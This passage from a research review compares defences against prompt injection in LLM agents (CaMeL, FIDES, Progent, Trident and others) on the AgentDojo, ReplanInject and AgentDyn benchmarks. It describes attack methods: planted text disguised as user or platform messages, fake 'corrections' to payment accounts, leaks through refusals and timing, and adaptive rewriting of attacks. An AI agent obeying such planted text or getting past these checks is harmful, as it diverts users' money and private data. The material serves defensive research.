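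The paper also proves a more general result about a monitor that permanently withdraws every tool a planted instruction could call. If it does this as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, any fixed plan is secure against planted instructions that each trigger a single call. The proof covers the contents and order of messages but not their timing. This approach would suit an agent that summarises mail for its user, but an agent that has to reply to the mail would lose the tool it needs to send the reply.

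Requiring the user to approve the exact message still lets the agent reply, but the timing of the reply can leak private information. Suppose the user has approved a reply, and a planted instruction makes the agent try to send a private value first. The monitor allows the attempt only if the value is identical to the approved text. The attacker receives the same message either way, but slightly earlier if the two match. This risk seems minor for a long email and more serious if the approved reply is "yes" or "no".

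### Leaks through refused calls

A refusal can also reveal a secret. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows a planted instruction to read a protected password file. The monitor blocks the call and returns "permission denied". A missing file would have returned "file not found", so the refusal shows that the file exists. The agent then emails this fact to the attacker. The email passes a check on where its contents came from, because the refused call returned no data to label.

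One such fact may not matter much, but an attacker can test many files or records and collect the answers. The same method works on people's data. An agent's refusal to open an employee's disciplinary record may reveal that the record exists. A reply such as "I can't share Mark's diagnosis" confirms that Mark has a diagnosis, so FlowSeal's content checker has instructions to block messages that confirm or deny a protected fact.

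Dongol describes a version that uses a list of approved web addresses. A planted instruction tells the agent to fetch a permitted newsletter if a secret is 0 and the attacker's own page otherwise. The monitor correctly blocks the attacker's page, but an attacker who can observe whether the agent requested the newsletter learns from the missing request that the secret is not 0.

Chinaei's defence, ARM, records refused calls as well as successful ones. After a refusal, it blocks the agent's next call because the refusal may have influenced that call. In the password example, ARM would block the email that follows the refused read. The check is ordinary code and takes less than a millisecond.

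The evidence for ARM is thin. Chinaei tested it on three hand-built attacks, only one of which involved a refusal, and compared it with a deliberately simple alternative. ARM stopped all three and the alternative stopped none. Chinaei acknowledges that ARM can block a harmless call that happens to follow a refusal, and can miss a leak that passes through several further calls.

Blocking the next call after a refusal would be a serious problem for agents that recover by trying something else. Progent gives the agent the reason for a refusal and prompts it to try a different call, and much of APPA's utility came from suggesting permitted alternatives.

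Dongol recommends that refusals not reveal the arguments of the refused call. An operator can also give the agent the same short message whether a record is missing or forbidden, and send the full reason to the user or a private log. This removes the clue in the password example and lets the agent keep working. But it slows some legitimate work, because an agent that mistypes a file name will no longer learn that from the error.

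## Which designs finish realistic work under attack?

Developers usually test a defence with their own choice of models, tasks and rules, so their published figures are hard to compare. In November 2026, *Trident* compared its own system with CaMeL, Progent, FIDES and an agent with no defence, using the same models and tasks. The designs rank quite differently on the two benchmarks it used.

### AgentDojo and ReplanInject

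In AgentDojo's standard attack, the planted text poses as an important message from the user, asking the agent to do something else first.

Costa and colleagues count only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as data-dependent. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only six that require the agent to revise its plan. Its count is probably lower because it treats a request such as "pay the bill in this file" as fully plannable, since the agent reads the file and sends the money whatever the bill contains. By either count, AgentDojo rarely tests whether an agent can change its plan.

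Trident's developers built ReplanInject to test this directly. It has 45 tasks: 21 in banking, 14 in office work, six in Slack and four in travel. All but two leave part of the plan to untrusted content:

| What the user leaves to the content | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| A condition or a choice, such as whether a venue is confirmed | 22 |
| Which actions to take, and how many | 18 |
| Everything, as in "do what this email says" | 3 |

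The attacker's text is inside content the agent has to read, so a defence can't score well by refusing to read that content. Each task has two attacker goals, and the planted text for each goal is written in four styles. It may continue an email in its author's voice, imitate a notice from the platform, report a false error and present the attack as the fix, or ask for a change to the agent's security policy. This gives 360 attacked runs, which the developers repeated three times for each system and model.

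### Two measures of attack success

Progent, Trident and one version of FIDES can ask the user for approval, so their attack success rates depend on the user's answers. *Trident* reports one rate for a user who approves every request and another for a careful user who rejects any request that shows the attacker's call, for example by naming the attacker's account. In the second case, an attack succeeds only if the attacker's call runs without such a request appearing first.

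No real users took part. The developers approved every request during the runs and calculated the second rate from the records. An operator's actual rate should fall between the two, depending on how attentive its users are.

The careful user is very careful indeed, and rejects a payment to a criminal's account even if nothing on the screen looks wrong.

### Results on AgentDojo

This table covers the two models that the developers tested with every design. The utility figures come from runs under attack, and the attack success rates assume that the user approves everything.

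| Design | Utility, GPT-4.1 | Utility, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attack success, GPT-4.1 | Attack success, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.9% | 86.8% | 34.1% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 50.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 64.0% | 85.1% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| FIDES without approvals | 26.8% | 39.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| FIDES with approvals | 46.0% | 83.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Trident | 64.0% | 82.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

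With GPT-4.1, Progent and Trident completed more work under attack than the undefended agent, because the attacks often diverted the undefended agent. Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack without a defence, so its results show only how much each defence reduces utility. Progent, Trident and FIDES with approvals reduced it slightly, while CaMeL and FIDES without approvals reduced it greatly.

The one successful attack on Trident that a careful user could not have stopped occurred with another model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent followed a planted instruction to visit a web page, which the root policy for the Slack suite allowed in any task without approval. This was only one attack in 909, but the visit was an outgoing call, and an attacker could have put private data in the page's address. Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluations should also examine unauthorised effects that are possible but did not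 occur in any test run. By that standard, the policy had a gap in every Slack task.

### Results on ReplanInject

The gaps between the designs are much wider on ReplanInject. A dash means that the design did not ask for approval.

| Design | Model | Utility under attack | Attack success, everything approved | Attack success, careful user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 68.1% | – |
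| CaMeL | GPT-4.1 | 9.8% | 0.0% | – |
| Progent | GPT-4.1 | 35.4% | 33.1% | 11.9% |
| FIDES without approvals | GPT-4.1 | 5.1% | 0.1% | – |
| FIDES with approvals | GPT-4.1 | 36.6% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Trident | GPT-4.1 | 54.2% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| No defence | Sonnet 4.5 | 58.9% | 12.9% | – |
| CaMeL | Sonnet 4.5 | 8.8% | 0.0% | – |
| Progent | Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| FIDES without approvals | Sonnet 4.5 | 3.3% | 0.0% | – |
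| FIDES with approvals | Sonnet 4.5 | 75.2% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Trident | Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

The developers also tested Progent and Trident with two open models. With gpt-oss-120b, Progent completed 33.9% of attacked runs and Trident 55.2%. With Gemma 4 31B, Progent completed 68.7% and Trident 74.2%.

The next table shows how often each design asked for approval on ReplanInject and how much it cost. The ranges cover all the models tested with each design, two each for CaMeL and FIDES and four for each of the others.

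| Design | Requests per attacked run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | $0.005 to $0.045 |
| CaMeL | – | $0.063 to $0.120 |
| Progent | 1.17 to 3.29 | $0.012 to $0.102 |
| FIDES without approvals | – | $0.032 to $0.089 |
| FIDES with approvals | 1.19 to 1.46 | $0.038 to $0.115 |
| Trident | 0.91 to 1.25 | $0.10 to $0.24 |

Trident is the most expensive. At these rates, an agent using it for 200 such tasks a day would cost $20 to $48 and ask its user for approval roughly 200 times. The interruptions would probably bother most companies more than the cost. Trident asked for approval about half as often on AgentDojo, where the agent's actions depend less on the content it reads.

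### Why CaMeL and FIDES stop working

CaMeL fixes its program in advance, but in ReplanInject, what the program should do often depends on the content. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed only 116 of its 1,215 runs, with and without an attack combined.

CaMeL's policy ended 574 of the failed runs by refusing a call that contained nothing from the attacker. It refused these calls because they depended on untrusted data, as most useful calls in these tasks do. In another 377 runs, the reading model failed to extract what the program needed. Better models might fix many of the extraction failures, but not the refusals, which follow from the policy.

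FIDES without approvals completed even fewer tasks, because its rules usually block the next step once the planning model has read the content. On AgentDojo's 20 data-dependent tasks, CaMeL and FIDES without approvals completed 13.7% to 21.9% of attacked runs, while Trident completed 52.7% to 64.4%.

For work like ReplanInject's, an operator who turned either agent off would lose at most about one finished task in ten.

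### How attacks got past Progent

Progent's policy updates let it handle tasks that CaMeL can't, but they can also let planted text widen the policy. When the user approved every update, attacks on ReplanInject succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of runs, depending on the model.

A careful user would have stopped many of these attacks, but not all. Between 5.8% and 11.9% succeeded without any approval request that showed the user the attacker's call. In those cases, the policy presumably already allowed the call, or the user had approved a broader rule that covered it. For example, a request to let the agent pay suppliers doesn't include the account an attacker later provides.

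The developers also measured how much of the attacker's text reached each planning model. Planted passages in ReplanInject averaged 428 characters, and the models in the undefended agent and Progent typically received 376 to 400 of those characters. Trident's planning model never received a piece longer than 46 characters, and the longer pieces it did receive also appeared in unattacked runs of the same task or in the model's own requests.

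### FIDES with approvals compared with Trident

Using Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of attacked runs and Trident completed 64.4%, even though Trident's developers built the benchmark.

FIDES's lead over Trident comes entirely from the 18 tasks in which the actions depend on the content. FIDES lets its planning model read the content, then asks the user to approve the calls that the rules would block. On these tasks, it asked for approval about twice per run. On the other 27 tasks, Trident completed 89.5% of attacked runs and FIDES completed 88.6%.

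The order reverses when each run is limited to one approval. With Sonnet 4.5, Trident completed 57.3% of attacked runs and FIDES completed 54.7%. With GPT-4.1, Trident completed 48.1% and FIDES completed 31.1%.

Approvals also weaken FIDES's usual guarantee. Its planning model read free text derived from untrusted data in 73% of runs with GPT-4.1 and 90% with Sonnet 4.5. Once it had, the user's judgement was the only check on a blocked call. In Trident, even an approved call has to satisfy the administrator's root policy. FIDES with approvals could suit a user who reviews each request carefully, but a hurried user would be safer with Trident.

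The main uncertainty for both designs is how hurried users would behave. In Trident's attacked ReplanInject runs, only 5.7% to 8.8% of the approval requests showed the attacker's call. Even under constant attack, users would have to stay alert while approving 10 to 17 legitimate requests for each malicious one they saw. If they wrongly approved one in ten of the malicious requests, attacks would have succeeded in at most 0.6% of the recorded runs.

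Most attacks that succeeded when the user approved everything (148 of 175) came from the same 18 tasks.

### Why Trident leaves tasks unfinished

Trident completed only 22.0% to 41.4% of attacked runs on those 18 tasks. Hiding text from the planning model seems to have caused few of the failures. The developers read 48 randomly chosen failed runs with GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. In 27, the planning model chose the wrong record, value or tool. In 18, the reading model answered incorrectly or the planning model stopped too early. Only one run failed because the planning model needed text that Trident had hidden, and the other two failed for other reasons.

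Newer models should therefore help Trident more than they help CaMeL, whose most common failure was a refusal. Nobody has tested this on ReplanInject.

The protection in these results came mainly from hiding the text, checking the calls and asking the user. The influence and feedback budgets did not contribute because the developers set them too high to take effect. A typical ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback. The developers estimated that, with GPT-4.1, capping each budget at 32 bits would reduce utility under attack from 54.2% to 49.0%, and attack success when everything is approved from 4.1% to 3.1%.

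### How far to trust the comparison

Trident's developers ran every system, wrote the ReplanInject tasks and wrote Trident's root policies for them, so they had many chances to favour their own design, even unintentionally. To limit this, they wrote the policies before running Trident. They also tested it with GPT-4.1 and generic policies that allowed every read and required a task rule or an approval for every change. Utility under attack fell only from 54.2% to 52.5%, so Trident's lead over the other systems doesn't depend on carefully written root policies.

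The developers avoided the newest models because those models resist the attacks in these benchmarks too well to show what a defence adds. This makes the comparison useful for judging the designs, but readers can infer little about current products from the attack success rates.

Some results also differ sharply from those in the systems' own papers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes CaMeL's original result as 77% of AgentDojo tasks completed under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL scored 46.4% and 50.8% in the new runs. The original test used o3, a reasoning model that was probably better than GPT-4.1 at writing complete programs.

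Without attacks, FIDES completed 60.8% of AgentDojo tasks in Costa and colleagues' tests, which used o1, but only 38.1% in the new tests, which used Sonnet 4.5. This may be partly because the new tests enforced only the trusted-action rule, while Costa and colleagues also allowed some outgoing calls that satisfied only the permitted-flow rule. The new tests also used a different implementation of FIDES, the one in Microsoft's Agent Framework.

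Such gaps are a good reason to compare designs only within one set of tests. They also mean that utility could easily change by 20 points if an operator chooses a different model or a slightly different policy.

### AgentDyn

Li and colleagues provide a second comparison that doesn't involve Trident. Their benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects on GitHub and daily life, with 560 attacked cases. The average task takes 7.1 steps and involves about three applications, compared with 3.5 steps and one or two applications in AgentDojo.

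Every AgentDyn task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a shop's checkout page may tell the agent to verify the account with a one-time password that has just arrived by email. A defence that makes the agent ignore all outside instructions stops it at this page, although the same defence would not hurt its performance on most AgentDojo tasks.

The table gives results under AgentDojo's standard attack. PIGuard is the filter that removes suspected injections. DRIFT writes a plan and rules at the start, and a language model then judges whether the agent may depart from them. Some of AgentDyn's developers also worked on PIGuard and DRIFT.

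| Defence | Utility, GPT-4o | Attack success, GPT-4o | Utility, Sonnet 4.5 | Attack success, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 37.8% | 70.7% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 5.8% | 1.7% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| DRIFT | 27.1% | 0.8% | 27.2% | 0.2% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models. Li and colleagues attribute this to its fixed program, which is probably the main reason. Missing or unsuitable policies could also have contributed. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each suite.

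Progent's result is more surprising because Progent can change its policy during a task. Its best utility under attack was 26.4%, with Kimi-K2.5. Li and colleagues found that it had trouble choosing the right permissions when there were more tools. Its mistakes added up over a long task until it had blocked nearly every useful tool.

With Sonnet 4.5, Progent reduced the attack success rate by 0.7 percentage points and utility by 56 points. That would be a bad trade if the standard attack were the only danger, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against recent models. When they wrote attacks to suit the scenarios, the success rate against an undefended Sonnet 4.5 rose to 3.0%, and a determined attacker could presumably succeed more often.

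Meta SecAlign, a version of the open model Llama 3.3 trained to ignore instructions in data, had the best balance between finishing tasks and resisting attacks. It completed 53.4% of attacked runs, and attacks succeeded in 9.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that training may be the more practical approach. But Narisetty and colleagues point out that in Nasr and colleagues' study, adaptive attacks against Meta SecAlign succeeded 96% of the time, so its score against a fixed attack gives little assurance.

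### Defences tested against attackers who adapt

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe made the broader criticism that developers had tested systems such as CaMeL, FIDES and Progent mainly on fixed sets of attacks. Trained models and filters had also looked secure in such tests until Nasr and colleagues broke them. Systems that enforce rules outside the model might do better, because an attacker can't persuade ordinary code, but nobody had shown this with a standard, independent test.

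One attack on Progent used planted text that described the malicious action as a routine step already authorised. The text was meant to persuade the model that writes Progent's policy to allow the action. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Test | Attack success | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
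| Progent, adapted attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adapted attack succeeded less often than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its softer wording made the agent less likely to obey, so the low attack success rate against Progent may partly reflect a weak attack. They tested only eight tasks in each of three suites, and in one suite no attack worked even without a defence.

*AutoDojo* is a much stronger test. A language model rewrites the planted text over six rounds, and its only feedback is how often each version has worked. With an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, the rewriting raised the attack success rate from zero to 28.0% against PIGuard and from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT. The rate reached 7.7% against Progent, which was no real improvement on the standard attack. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also lost the most utility on four of the five models.

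The results also depended on how much of the task the user left to the content. With no defence, the standard attack succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user specified everything, 63.9% when the content supplied a detail such as an amount, and 87.5% when the content determined the action. When the content determines the action, planted text doesn't have to look like an instruction. In one banking run, the attacker disguised the text as part of a bill with updated payment details. It contained no command for PIGuard to remove, and the agent paid the attacker.

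Only four of the 57 AgentDojo tasks in this test relied on the content to specify the action, so the 87.5% comes from 24 cases. But the pattern also appeared in two of AgentDyn's three suites. For Progent and DRIFT, the attack success rate on AgentDojo stayed at or below 11% for all three kinds of task. *AutoDojo* explains that these systems often allowed only reading tools when the user hadn't specified an action. This restriction blocks the attack but can also prevent the agent from doing what the user wanted.

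Trident's developers tried adaptive attacks on ReplanInject with GPT-4.1. The most successful one presented the attacker's value as a correction to an action the user had requested, such as a new account number for an expected payment. If the user approved everything, this attack succeeded in 10.0% of runs against Trident and 42.6% against Progent.

No adaptive attack on Trident succeeded without a request that showed the user the attacker's call. But the assumption that the user is careful seems least safe in the "correction" attack, because the user expects a request to pay the supplier and only the account number is wrong.

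Another attack split the malicious action into eight parts to overwhelm the user with requests, but Trident still sent only 0.92 per run, about the same as before.

These tests address part of LaunchSafe's criticism. Adaptive attackers have now seriously tested CaMeL, Progent and Trident, and none failed as badly as the filters did. Neither *AutoDojo* nor the adaptive tests in *Trident* included FIDES.

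### Six outgoing workflows

No benchmark compares these designs on the jobs most people give an outgoing agent. The next table therefore applies each design's rules to six common workflows. Entries marked "measured" come from the ReplanInject or AgentDojo results, and all others are inferences. For FIDES, the table assumes the trusted-action rule.

| Workflow | CaMeL | FIDES | Progent | Trident |
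|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a known contact | Allows it if the address comes from a trusted source | Allows it if the email's text stays hidden from the planning model | Allows any text to that address | Allows it if the root policy covers the contact |
| Send a summary to a manager | Allows it, unless a policy on readers forbids it | Allows it if the emails stay hidden | Allows any text to the manager | Allows it, with the summary hidden from the planning model |
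| Research the open web | Allows planned searches, but may refuse links found on the way | Blocks further page requests once the planning model has read a page, unless the user approves | Allows page requests if the policy includes the tool, perhaps with private data in the address | Allows pages that the policies cover. Measured: one attack succeeded through a page visit |
| Post to an outside service | Allows it if the user chose the destination and the policy accepts the text | Allows it if only trusted data influenced the decision | Allows any text to a permitted destination | Allows a permitted destination, but does not check the text for secrets |
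| Triage an inbox | Handles only the kinds of email its program anticipates | Handles fixed categories if the policy accepts typed answers, and otherwise needs approvals | Handles new requests, but needs approval to expand the policy | Handles requests that fit the task's rules, and asks about others |
| Obey an email | Measured: completed about one ReplanInject run in ten | Measured: almost no runs without approvals, and about two requests per run with them when the content decided the actions | Measured: completed more than CaMeL, but attacks could widen the policy | Measured: completed 22% to 41% of attacked runs when the content decided the actions |

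For the first two workflows, the user's request determines the steps, so an operator has little need for Trident's extra flexibility. None of these tests measured whether a design would keep the project's budget out of a reply to a supplier. CaMeL's policies on readers and FIDES's permitted-flow rule can keep it out, but Progent and Trident would let through a reply that contained it.
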